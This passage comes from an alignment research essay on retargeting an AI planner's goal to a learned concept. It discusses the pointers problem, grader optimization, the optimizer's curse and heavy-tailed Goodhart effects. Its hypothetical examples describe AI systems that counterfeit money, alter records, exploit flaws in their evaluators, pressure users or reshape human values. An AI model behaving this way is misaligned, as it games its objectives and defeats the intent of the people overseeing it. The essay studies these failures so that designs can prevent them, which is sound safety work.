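Aiming at the thing in the world is the obvious choice if that thing exists, but it may not. Someone might want ghosts to be happy. That preference makes sense within his model of the world and may correspond to nothing outside it. "Tree", by contrast, picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Even an alien could recognise the pattern and learn about one tree by examining another. Wentworth's problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

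Retargeting requires what the engineer means by "a million dollars" to match the AI's concept, and that concept to match actual dollars. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to expect both matches, at least for things like trees. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that tools for reading an AI's whole world model would solve the pointers problem, because engineers could then define goals over abstract variables instead of sense data. It adds that retargeting might become easier, since engineers might need to find only the target, not the planner. Such tools would help an engineer locate the money concept, but even perfect ones wouldn't separate real money from counterfeit if the model uses a single variable for both.

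Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, discusses a harder mismatch in a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*. People talk about depression as if it were one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a group of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI that models these phenomena separately may have no concept of depression at all. It shouldn't try to convince people that depression has gone away, but it also shouldn't use people's cruder model, because that would make its help less effective.

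Demski suggests that people judge the AI's model by whether they believe its estimates track the true value of what they care about. If the target were agreement with people's own estimates, the AI could succeed by fooling them. On Demski's standard, people can trust the AI's judgement of depression more than their own, as they might trust a brilliant psychiatrist's. This gives the referent goal a meaning even when no variable in the AI's model exactly matches the human concept. But people would have to judge whether the AI's estimates stay reliable for plans unlike any they have seen, which are the plans where a hard search causes trouble.

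### When training never separated two things

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski considers a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If it learns to classify camera images, it can satisfy the classifier by showing the camera a video of bridge-building. Engineers can add such videos as negative examples, but they can't anticipate every trick. A better design first learns a model of the world by prediction and then learns a classifier that reads the model's state. This system would probably reject even a new kind of trick because nobody is building a bridge. If its model of physics changes, it can relearn the classifier from the original examples.

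This design still has a serious problem. Because people labelled the examples, "bridge" could mean "the situations that people labelled as bridges for this system". This meaning fits the training data at least as well as the intended one, and more negative examples won't rule it out because it matches every label by definition. Similarly, the money-managing system could interpret its goal as "whatever the records show". If it gave that meaning a probability of 61%, altering the records would score slightly higher than earning the money, even under the referent goal.

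A concept learned through prediction may be less vulnerable to this, because the system learns it without labels. But if an engineer finds the concept using a probe trained on labelled examples, the choice of target still depends on those labels.

Philosophers of mind call a closely related difficulty the *disjunction problem*, a name Jerry Fodor made familiar. Suppose a concept refers to whatever activates it. If cows on dark nights sometimes activate a person's horse concept, the concept refers to "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person makes no mistake in calling such a cow a horse. By this theory, the system's money concept refers to "genuine or convincingly forged dollars", and the counterfeiting plan achieves its goal. To explain what went wrong, a theory of reference has to allow that a concept can be activated by something it doesn't refer to.

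*Teleosemantics*, a family of theories associated with Ruth Millikan among others, uses function to explain how a representation can be wrong. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump, because pumping explains why evolution preserved hearts. Similarly, a representation refers to whatever it has the function of tracking. The natural counterpart of evolution for a trained network is training, so a concept refers to whatever it had to track for the network to do well. If a money concept helped the network during training by tracking genuine dollars, it would be wrong if it activated on a forged note.

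Two descriptions of the function may fit the same history. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural surroundings are mostly flies. Philosophers disagree about whether evolution favoured a fly detector or a detector of small, dark, moving things. One argument for flies is that only food kept frogs alive, but a frog that snapped at anything small, dark and moving would have caught the same flies.

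Training pushes a network to distinguish real banknotes from forged ones only if the difference affects something the network has to predict. For example, if its data include banks refusing forged notes, a concept that lumps the two together leads to worse predictions. The same would be true of diamonds and "Liemonds", some alignment writers' name for lookalikes that a diamond concept accepts.

Theories about what a concept refers to make no difference to a planner with the current-concept goal, because it follows the concept's responses whatever they refer to. The theories do matter for the referent goal, because the system has to assign a probability to each possible meaning. If its evidence never distinguishes between two meanings, their relative probabilities depend entirely on its starting assumptions. This is why the choice between 10% and 70% in the money example decided whether the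 system turned to counterfeiting.

### Letting the system go on learning what the goal means

Demski suggests having people judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could classify made-up cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody labels anything. That would separate "bridge" from "what people labelled as a bridge". For the money-managing system, the cases could include forged notes that no bank will ever detect. The system would have to describe such cases in terms people understand, and Demski regards explaining an AI's learned model as a large problem of its own.

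The referent goal is close to what Everitt and colleagues call *direct learning*. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it never observes, and treats what people tell it as evidence about that function. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, it goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the user's corrections are trustworthy. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those above, the agent's only reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative.

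The money example shows why such a system would ask. If it assigns 70% probability to the meaning "anything that passes for dollars", counterfeiting without asking has an expected score of 0.63. Suppose that asking the owner settles the meaning without lowering the score. The system then has a 70% chance of counterfeiting for a score of 0.90 and a 30% chance of earning the money for a score of 0.60, so its expected score is 0.81. It therefore asks, and the owner presumably says that she wants genuine dollars. A planner with the current-concept goal gains nothing from her answer unless the answer helps it predict what will happen, because the answer doesn't change *C*<sub>now</sub>.

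The referent goal has problems too. Designers have to supply a rule for how people's words and actions relate to what they intend, because the system never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn the rule by comparing the two. If the rule is wrong, the system may dismiss a correct objection as uninformative. The system's incentive to gather information may also be strong enough that it uses unacceptable means. Everitt and colleagues give the example of forcefully interrogating the user. Demski's follow-up adds that a system that is still uncertain about human values may have an incentive to change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

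Everitt and colleagues discuss an alternative that avoids some of this. The agent estimates what reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximises that function. Pressuring people now doesn't change what they would have chosen under the harmless policy. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under that policy.

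### Whether a planner can care about anything outside its model

One might object that these distinctions make no difference, because a planner only handles predictions of dollars. All three formulas are averages over what its model predicts, so in that sense it can only optimize over its own model.

That is true of how the planner computes its scores, but the scores can still be about different things. The model may have one variable for the company's balance and another for what the system will later believe about the balance. A planner has a strong reason to alter its records if its goal uses the second variable, but no reason if its goal uses the first. Hibbard consults his mental model when he thinks about his dogs, yet he wants the dogs to be happy and would be worse off by his own standards if he only came to believe they were. *The Pointers Problem* similarly describes how the variables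 in an agent's model seem to the agent to be real things it can learn about.

The goal determines what a planner has reason to check. A planner with the current-concept goal can have reason to check whether the printing press works or whether the company's account is really full, because better predictions help it choose better plans. It has no reason to check whether forged notes count as money, because its concept already gives them the highest score. A planner with the referent goal has reason to check that too, but only for meanings it can represent. If its model cannot distinguish a genuine note from a good forgery, it cannot yet consider "genuine dollars" as a possible meaning, and the owner's answer won't help until it learns the difference.

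## Checking whether the planner hunts for high scores

The planner ranks plans by a score that is sometimes wrong, whichever version of the goal an engineer writes. The harm these errors do depends on how the system uses the score. Someone who wants a pleasant evening usually thinks of two or three options and picks the one that sounds best, so her judgement can be fairly poor without much going wrong. Searching millions of possible evenings for the one that sounds best would be much riskier. In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that an agent that aims for a high evaluation will find the evaluator's mistakes, whatever the evaluator is supposed to measure. Turner went on to argue that capable agents need not work this way.

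### The argument against grader optimization

Turner and Baker consider designs that divide an AI into an actor, which suggests plans, and a grader, which rates them. To get diamonds, an engineer would need a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce and an actor that suggests whatever the grader rates highest. Their argument against this has four steps:

1. If the engineer succeeds with the actor, it aims at high ratings. Diamonds matter to it only as a way of getting them.
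2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so the grader will be badly wrong about some of them.
3. Some of these errors will be large enough to put a useless plan above every plan that makes diamonds.
4. A capable actor will find such a plan, and a more capable actor will find it sooner.

They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well (the *value-child*), or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (the *evaluation-child*). At first both do their homework. But the evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother's judgement, and she has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that involve being near the teacher rate slightly higher than they should. He starts to work a little less and spend more time near the gym. Much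 later, when he understands her judgement in detail, he discovers that writing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees gets a rating of 10 million, while hard work gets 8 or 9. The value-child has no reason to write the symbols, because writing them isn't working hard.

The evaluation-child never tampers with his mother. He rates plans before he acts, using an accurate model of her judgement. The current-concept goal similarly relies on a fixed copy of the concept, so Turner and Baker's argument still applies to it. The argument isn't about rewards in training. An engineer can reward a system for touching diamonds without producing one that aims at rewards.

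One of their cases closely resembles retargeting. In it, an agent predicts the world a hundred years ahead using a human-like concept of diamonds, and rates each plan by how strongly the agent's desire for diamonds responds to the prediction. The more active the diamond concept is, the stronger the response. Turner and Baker expect the winning plan to fill the future with objects that activate the concept as strongly as possible, which need not be diamonds.

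They also note that simple goals seem to be no easier than complicated ones. Nobody knows how to write a grader for petting dogs or moving a single strawberry that would withstand a superintelligent actor, so they blame the design rather than the complexity of human values. Turner agreed that a grader can't be fooled if it gives 1 to a single listed plan and 0 to everything else, though the engineer must already know that plan. He also accepts that perfect graders may exist in principle. He gave a probability of about 95% that nobody will train one that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates, and the third step of the argument depends on them. How often a useless plan outranks every good one will differ between concepts.

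### Using an evaluation without aiming at it

Many readers took Turner and Baker to be objecting to evaluation in general, so Turner added an example to clarify. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he uses an evaluation, but his aim is a good day with his brother. He would be a grader-optimizer only if his main or only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would evaluate as most fun.

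Turner describes the value-child's first day at school to show how someone can plan without aiming at a high evaluation. The boy's friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream in the maths lesson and learn less. This prediction triggers his desire to work hard, and he uses his planning ability for the small task of getting away from the conversation. He asks a classmate about problem three and starts walking. He compares futures and changes his plans because of a bad prediction, but he never looks for the plan that would make him feel most hard-working.

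On Turner's account, a value is a collection of influences on decisions. Past rewards build up these influences, and each one acts in certain situations. Someone who values candy may reach for it when he sees it, or plan to get some when he is hungry. He would still value candy if one of these influences were removed, so they don't have to be perfect. They also don't add up to a number that he tries to maximise. Turner warns that if someone located the part of a brain that responds to candy and searched for whatever activated it most, the search would probably find a situation that falsely triggers it, even though the person really does like candy. This warning applies directly to retargeting, because a concept that guides decisions well as one influence among many can be a bad guide when it is the only thing a search maximises.

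Turner adds that a reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, will try not to fool itself. Such an agent decides what to think about next by predicting where the thought will lead. Suppose it wants diamonds and could either study better ways of making them or imagine in detail a superintelligence that would talk it into a bad plan. It predicts that imagining the superintelligence would lead to few diamonds, so it studies diamond-making. Choosing its thoughts this way lets the agent avoid the worst of the optimizer's curse.

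Turner accepts that such an agent can make mistakes. One commenter imagined the value-child reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him work harder, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen and that the boy would be overrating the surgery. He argues that the boy will make fewer such errors because he isn't looking for them.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, doubted that this is reassuring enough. He pointed out that people reflect on their thinking and consider few plans, yet still invent cults and crazy ideologies. An AI that does as much thinking as a whole society may come across dangerous ideas about as often as one. Turner replied that much of the danger for people comes from other people who design ideas to win them over. He raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but did not think the objection undermined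 his case against grader optimization.

### Diamonds and Liemonds

In an online discussion about whether an AI's safety properties must withstand deliberate attack, one participant, the pessimist, said the attacker would be the AI's own planner. An agent might have a network that predicts the world, a network that suggests actions, and a value function, which is a learned network that scores outcomes. The agent searches through possible futures and takes the action whose outcome scores best. If the value function gives some bad outcomes very high scores, the search will lead the agent toward them.

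The other participant, the optimist, replied that an agent uses its planner as a tool. The agent asks for a route to the bar or a way to get promoted, and it can reject an answer that is too extreme or conflicts with its other goals. It doesn't normally ask for whatever would maximize its value function's output.

Their test case was the Liemond, a lookalike that a diamond concept classifies as a diamond. They assumed Liemonds were much easier to produce, so an agent could score far higher by making them than by making diamonds. The pessimist imagined the agent choosing between three research projects: simulating other superintelligences, learning to make diamonds and learning to make Liemonds. A reflective agent rejects the first because the simulated superintelligences might manipulate it. It then picks Liemonds because, by its own standards, they are the best way to get what it wants.

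The optimist asked why the agent would think of Liemonds at all. They require a different process, so nobody makes them by accident while trying to make diamonds. In training, the agent received rewards for getting diamonds and for the kinds of thinking that led to diamonds. It never received a reward for looking for loopholes in its own concept. Out in the world, it will study geology or ask a jeweller, and what it learns will mostly be about diamonds. (The optimist thought this would also sharpen the concept.)

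The pessimist answered that this makes the agent sound unintelligent. A system that can invent new things will think of plans it was never rewarded for. For example, people who value saving lives sometimes consider freezing heads so that a computer can one day run the minds, although nothing in human evolution rewarded that idea. Even if training left the agent unable to think of 995 out of 1,000 ways to make Liemonds, a good search might still find one of the other five.

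The pessimist and the optimist also disagreed about what training does to a habit of trying odd tricks. The pessimist expected that when people marked an outcome as bad, training would correct the value function but not weaken the habit. Each new loophole would then reward the habit again until the value function was corrected. The optimist thought the habit would lose influence anyway, because ordinary ways of making diamonds would earn reward much more steadily. Neither had experimental evidence to settle the disagreement.

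The pessimist then proposed a planner simple enough to write down. It chooses each possible history *h* of the world with probability

*P*(*h*) = exp(*U*(*h*)/*T*) / Σ<sub>h′</sub> exp(*U*(*h*′)/*T*)

where *U* is the score and *T* a small number. The smaller *T* is, the more the probability concentrates on the histories with the highest scores. The optimist agreed that for such an agent the score would have to withstand a search for its errors. More generally, if an agent gave its planner the goal of maximising the value function, the planner would behave as the pessimist said.

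But the optimist didn't expect capable agents to plan like this, because considering every history would take far too much computation. Instead, an agent would use a learned generator to produce a few candidate plans and choose among them. Suppose a program generates 10,000 pictures of faces and a flawed face detector picks the best five. The optimist was willing to bet that all five would still be faces, since a program trained to draw faces rarely produces the strange patterns that fool a detector. The pessimist agreed that this works as long as the selection is too weak to find such a pattern among the generator's outputs. Nobody knows how much selection it would take to find a plan that similarly fools the agent's evaluation in the real world.

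By the end, much of the dispute was about which kind of planner a future AI would have. Both sides expected exploitation if the planner searched over everything and chose by score alone. If it chose among a few candidates from a generator shaped by good experience, the optimist had the stronger argument, but only as long as the generator rarely proposed Liemonds.

### Shah's and Byrnes's objections

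Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change and face an enormous range of plans. He also argued that an agent with its own values has the same conflict as an actor with a grader. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds as she understands them, and the AI ends up wanting diamonds as it understands them. If the AI then does something bizarre, she will say it exploited a loophole, while the AI will think it found a clever way to make lots of diamonds. The AI decides what counts as an adversarial input, so its efforts to avoid being fooled protect only its own understanding of the goal.

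After they talked, Turner said the apparent disagreement had come from unclear writing, and he added the clarification about his brother. He gave a fuller answer to someone else who made a similar point. He said that a child who likes mocha and a parent who likes latte want different things, but the child isn't searching for drinks that the parent overrates. Turner granted that an AI that wants paperclips will choose plans that are terrible for people, but he called this a different problem from the optimizer's curse.

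That answer is reasonable if the question is what goes on inside the AI. But someone judging a retargeting proposal cares about getting diamonds, and under both descriptions she gets a warehouse of Liemonds instead.

Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five changes, predicts their consequences, and keeps a change if the agent's diamond value responds more strongly than before. It repeats this until it finds no improvement. Rohin Shah said this looked like an ordinary search for a high score, and he asked what would have to change to turn it into a grader-optimizer.

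Turner pointed to the part that generates the changes. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because they have spent years learning about different things. Past success at making diamonds would have shaped the diamond-valuing agent's ideas. An agent rewarded for high ratings would have learned tricks for getting them, and it would readily think of studying the grader. Turner admitted that he had not found a satisfactory general definition of grader optimization.

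Shah accepted the point about experience but thought it changed the argument. If safety depends on what training rewarded, someone has to explain how training would reward the right things. It might instead produce an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah also argued that instilling the right values probably requires judging the agent's plans accurately during training, and someone who could do that would already have most of a good grader. He claimed only that it is unclear which of the two designs is more promising, not that they are the same.

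One of Turner's defenders answered that the grader design has an extra way to fail. Even if training succeeds and the actor aims at exactly the rating its designers chose, the rating must still be impossible to exploit. An agent that aims at diamonds needs only a correct idea of diamonds, and it can then work on its own mistakes. The defender hoped that reading the system's internal reasons would let people train it well without judging every plan.

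### Which description fits a retargeted planner

Wentworth's version of retargeting makes the concept the goal of the outermost search. If that search ranks plans only by how strongly the concept responds to the predicted future, it meets Turner's definition of grader optimization, even though the concept is part of the system and not an outside judge. This is the case in which the optimist expected exploitation. Calling the result an agent that values diamonds would be misleading, because the value-child's good behaviour came from more than his idea of hard work.

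Retargeting the money-managing system could remove what kept it from counterfeiting. Suppose that before retargeting, the system rarely generates criminal plans, and another part of it rejects those it does generate. It may never print counterfeit money, even though its money concept can't distinguish good forgeries from real notes. The engineer then makes the money concept the planner's only goal and disconnects the part that used to set goals, since it would interfere with the new one. The concept is no worse than before, but nothing now stops the planner from choosing counterfeiting, which scores 0.90, over honest work, which scores 0.60.

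The optimist is right that there is some protection at first, because a planner that has just received a new goal has never been rewarded for finding holes in the concept that defines it. But it also has no experience of reaching the goal, so an engineer will probably train it further to make it useful. If that training rewards a high predicted score while the concept stays fixed, it will reward plans that exploit holes along with good plans. The pessimist gave a similar warning about updating the rest of an agent while its value function stays the same. Rewarding measured outcomes instead would be safer, but it costs more and covers only plans that someone has carried out.

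A search can also find flaws in its evaluator without ever having been rewarded for finding them. The cross-entropy planner that Tian and colleagues interrupted was a fixed procedure with no learned habits and no model of its evaluator, yet it dropped working plans for failing ones with better predicted scores. This counts against the idea that exploitation requires the planner to have a motive. We can infer less from it about planners whose candidates come from good experience, because this one started from random actions and moved towards whatever scored well.

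Reflection would help a retargeted system avoid some errors. If the system can predict that a line of thought will leave it deluded and without diamonds, its diamond concept gives that future a low score. Reflection wouldn't help with Liemonds, because the system uses the same concept to choose a plan and to judge whether the plan is a mistake. It predicts a warehouse full of Liemonds, counts them as diamonds and finds no reason to reject the plan.

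A system with the referent goal could do better, because it treats its concept as evidence that may be wrong. Vivek Hebbar, whom Turner quotes, sketched an agent like this. Its evaluator is meant to approximate some ideal standard. The evaluator predicts that a very wide search for whatever it rates highest would find something that does badly by the ideal standard, so the agent doesn't run that search. Turner doubts that people work this way. An engineer could still try to build such an agent, but would have to add the uncertainty separately, because inserting a concept as the goal doesn't make the agent uncertain whether the concept is right.

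A milder form of retargeting would insert the concept as a request to a planner that considers a few plans, stops when one is good enough, and passes it to the rest of the system for approval. This is closer to the value-child. The phrase "set the planner's goal to the concept" describes both versions, so anyone proposing retargeting has to specify how the planner uses the goal.

### What to inspect

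The chance that the planner chooses a plan that exploits a hole depends on how many candidates it compares and how the generator that produces them was trained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate in 10,000 exploits a hole and that any such plan wins the comparison. If the planner draws five candidates independently, it has a 0.05% chance of choosing a bad plan. With 9,000, the chance is about 59%. If later training has raised the rate to one candidate in 50, even five candidates give a chance of nearly 10%. An inspector should therefore find out what training shaped the generator, whether that training rewarded predicted scores or true outcomes, and whether it continued after the retargeting.

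A planner can consider many more candidates than it presents. If it presents three options, it may have improved each of them over thousands of steps, comparing scores at every step. Turner's sketch considers only five changes at a time, but it keeps going until none of them helps. The count of candidates should include these comparisons and those in any inner search that uses the same concept. The stopping rule also matters. A planner that stops at the first plan above a threshold puts less optimization pressure on the concept than one that runs until the score no longer improves, although if the threshold is high, most of the plans above it may be bad.

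An inspector should also check whether another part of the system can reject the chosen plan, and on what grounds. A check that uses the same money concept will approve the forged notes. A check for illegal or very unusual plans could stop them, if retargeting has left it connected. The inspector should look just as carefully at what happens after a rejection. If the planner searches again until a plan passes, it is searching for plans that score well and get past the check, so the check has become part of the grader. The check gives more protection if a rejection ends the search or sends the plan to a person, and if nobody trains the planner on which plans got through.

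## Estimating how far search magnifies errors in the concept

In the example with one hole in 10,000 candidates, each score is either right or badly wrong. But most scores will be slightly wrong, some too high and some too low, and a planner that picks the candidate with the highest score will tend to pick one whose score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this tendency in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated its size in simple cases. Turner and Baker's argument against grader optimization relies on an extreme version of it.

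### Why the model overrates the winning plan

Let *S* be a plan's score and *T* its true outcome on the same scale, so that *S* − *T* is how much the model overrates the plan. Suppose the scores are unbiased, which means that the overrating averages zero for any plan that someone picks in advance. Call the plan with the highest score *a* and the plan with the best true outcome *b*. Then

*S*<sub>a</sub> − *T*<sub>a</sub> ≥ *S*<sub>a</sub> − *T*<sub>b</sub> ≥ *S*<sub>b</sub> − *T*<sub>b</sub>

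The first step holds because *b* has the better true outcome, and the second because *a* has the higher score. The last difference averages zero because the scores are unbiased and their errors don't affect which plan is really best. So the winner's score must, on average, be at least as high as its true outcome. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof, which works for any distribution of errors.

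To put a number on the overrating, suppose that all the plans are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The winner is then simply the plan with the largest error. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that one error is below *x* standard deviations, the chance that all *n* errors are below *x* is Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest error therefore averages, in standard deviations,

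*m*(*n*) = ∫ *x* · *n* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x*

where φ is the normal bell curve. This comes to 0.56 for two plans, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If the robot's model misjudges how close the block will get to the spot with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the best-looking of 1,000 equally good plans will look about 6.5 cm better than it is.

The overrating grows slowly with the number of plans. It is about 3.8 standard deviations for 9,000 plans, the most LeWorldModel's planner can score in one call, and would be about 6 for a billion. Longer plans also increase it. If each step adds an independent error of the same size, the winner's overrating grows with the square root of the number of steps, so making plans four times as long doubles it. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) derives how the overrating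 builds up, with later steps adding less than earlier ones.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but a planner's won't be. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chooser will take that option. If the two errors are always the same, the chance is 50% and the curse disappears. A planner scores all its candidates with the same world model and concept, so they share many errors, and an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect the choice. Similar plans will also have similar errors, so 9,000 variations on one push may amount to only a few dozen independent draws. However, the cross-entropy planner draws each round of candidates near the winners of the previous round,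 so it can follow an error to plans that independent guesses would almost never reach.

### When some plans really are better

Equally good plans are the worst case, because the scores have no real differences to detect. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and errors with a standard deviation of 1. With Δ = 1, someone who takes the highest estimate picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates the winner by 0.54 on average. With Δ = 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the overrating because of a mistake in a simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer’s Curse*, published the larger values.)

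With many candidates, it is convenient to treat the true outcomes as normally distributed too, with average μ and standard deviation τ. The best estimate of a plan's true outcome given its score is then

E[*T* | *S*] = μ + α(*S* − μ), where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it moves every score towards the average. If errors vary as much as true outcomes do, α is one half, and a plan that scores 4 points above average is probably about 2 points better than average. On average, a planner that uses these estimates no longer overrates the plan it chooses. But the correction requires values for μ, τ and σ, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that it works only if the assumed spread of true values matches the real one. When an engineer has just turned a concept into a goal, nobody knows how large the concept's errors are on untried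 plans.

If the errors are normal and of equal size, searching more plans still leads to a better choice, even though the model overrates that choice by more. When τ and σ are both 1, the best-scoring of 10 plans has a true outcome that is, on average, 1.1 above the mean, and the model overrates it by another 1.1. For the best-scoring of 1,000 plans, both figures are 2.3.

This changes when the model knows some kinds of plan much better than others. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 familiar plans whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the true outcomes still have a standard deviation of 1. The winner's true outcome averages 2.9. Now add 100 unfamiliar plans that are just as good on average and vary just as much, but whose errors have a standard deviation of 4. One of these will almost certainly win, with a score of around 10, but its true outcome averages only 0.6.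 Adding the unfamiliar plans has removed about four fifths of the benefit of searching. Shrinkage would prevent this if someone knew the error sizes, because it would multiply the familiar scores by 0.8 and the unfamiliar ones by 1/17.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are almost impossible. An error six standard deviations above average occurs about once in a billion draws. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as errors get larger, so a rare error can be enormous. A concept that is accurate for nearly all plans but very wrong for a few could have errors like this.

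Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how the average true outcome of plans that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises without limit. They assume that the score is the true outcome plus an independent error. If the tail of the error is light enough and the true outcome has no upper limit, this average also grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true outcome has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average returns to what it was before any selection, because an extreme score is then far more likely to come from a large error than from a very good plan.

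The table below gives approximate figures for an invented case. True outcomes are normally distributed across plans, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The normal errors also have a standard deviation of 1. For the heavy-tailed errors, the chance of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*², and a constant shift makes them average zero.

| Plans compared | True outcome of winner, normal errors | Overrating, normal errors | True outcome of winner, heavy-tailed errors | Overrating, heavy-tailed errors |
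|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.28 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.08 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 175 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a wider search finds a worse plan and reports a much better score for it.

A concept whose activation runs from 0 to 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, because no error can exceed 1. It can still mislead a planner badly, as in the money example, where the counterfeit notes scored 0.90 and were worth nothing. When bad plans reach the top of the scale, the score no longer separates them from good ones. Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Reward models score a language model's answers, so this is weak evidence about a concept that scores the predicted results of plans.

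Kwa and colleagues add that the independence they assume probably fails in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption. In one of its cases, large errors tend to go with low true values, and selecting for a high score drives the true value to zero, the lowest it can be. This happens faster when the errors have lighter tails, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls cases where further optimization reduces the true value "strong Goodhart". A retargeted planner could easily face such a case, because filling a warehouse with Liemonds leaves no room for diamonds.

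### A bound on what the planner can lose

All these averages depend on assumptions about how errors are distributed. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a bound that needs none of them. Their planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Write *ĉ*(*p*) for the predicted cost of plan *p* and *c*(*p*) for its true cost, and let *g* be the largest gap between the two, in either direction, over all the plans the planner considers. If *a* is the plan it chooses and *b* is the plan with the lowest true cost, then

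*c*(*a*) − *c*(*b*) ≤ 2*g*

The proof has three steps:

1. *c*(*a*) ≤ *ĉ*(*a*) + *g*, because no prediction is wrong by more than *g*.
2. *ĉ*(*a*) ≤ *ĉ*(*b*), because the planner chose *a*.
3. *ĉ*(*b*) ≤ *c*(*b*) + *g*, again because no prediction is wrong by more than *g*.

Together these give *c*(*a*) ≤ *c*(*b*) + 2*g*. Wentworth's remark that using a score within ε of the truth loses at most 2ε rests on the same argument. No smaller multiple of *g* works in general. For example, if the true cost is 2 for *b* and 8 for *a*, and the model predicts 5 for both, then the gap *g* is 3 and the planner may choose *a*, losing 6.

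Here are four invented plans for the robot, where the cost is the block's final distance from the spot in centimetres:

| Plan | Predicted cost | True cost | Predicted minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow push from the right | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Two short pushes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fast jab | 1 | 9 | −8 |
| Hooking the block round the lamp | 14 | 5 | +9 |

The largest gap is 9 cm, so the bound allows a loss of 18 cm. The planner chooses the jab and loses 7 cm compared with the slow push. The largest error, on the lamp plan, causes no loss because the planner doesn't choose that plan.

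Like Tian and colleagues, You and colleagues call a realised score the "true cost", so their *g* includes errors in the world model's predictions but not errors in the concept. But the proof doesn't depend on what *c* measures, so someone judging a retargeting proposal can let *c* be the shortfall in the true outcome, and *g* then includes the concept's errors as well. The choice matters a great deal for Liemonds. If the world model perfectly predicts that a plan will produce a warehouse of Liemonds, the gap between the plan's predicted and realised scores is zero, but the gap between its predicted score and the true outcome is about as large as it can be.

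### The errors that mislead a planner

The lamp plan suggests that the direction of an error matters more than its size. You and colleagues prove a second inequality that takes direction into account:

*c*(*a*) − *c*(*b*) ≤ [*ĉ*(*b*) − *c*(*b*)] + hole depth

The bracketed term is how much the model overestimates the cost of the best plan. The hole depth is the most it underestimates the cost of any plan. For the robot, the bound is 1 + 8 = 9, which is much closer to the actual loss of 7 than the first bound was.

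Overestimates also affect the loss, because the bracket counts them, so the conclusion that only underestimates matter is slightly too strong. If the model predicted 6 for the slow push instead of 3, a planner whose options did not include the jab would choose two short pushes and lose 2 cm. Still, if a model makes only overestimates, the result is never worse than it predicted, whereas an underestimate can make a disastrous plan look like the best one available. A search for the lowest prediction moves towards such plans, so even a rare underestimate matters if the search can reach it.

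Developers usually check a world model by its average prediction error on recordings held back from training. You et al. show that this check guarantees little. If the planner's candidates visit only states that appear in the recordings, and visit none of them more than 50 times as often as the recordings do, the mean squared prediction error for those candidates can be at most 50 times the error on the recordings. If the candidates reach states outside the recordings, no such limit exists. A model could predict every recorded push perfectly and still predict any result at all for the jab.

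In one Push-T problem from *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), the cross-entropy planner brought LeWorldModel's predicted cost down to 4.40, below the 4.75 of the expert's own actions, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. The search chose actions unlike the demonstrated ones, though the example doesn't establish that the new plan was worse. Pham and Bera note that not every optimized plan leaves the training data.

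You and colleagues also prove that the predicted cost can have a separate false minimum only if the predictor is at least partly nonlinear. A fully linear predictor gives a single bowl, but its bottom may still be in the wrong place if the world isn't linear, so a simpler predictor doesn't guarantee a good plan.

They then claim that the correlation between validation error (the average error on held-back recordings) and the planner's success must go to zero once plans leave the data. This doesn't follow from the proof. Low validation error may not guarantee success but could still be correlated with it, for example because better training improves predictions both on and off the data. Measuring the strength of that correlation requires an experiment.

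### What happened in trained models

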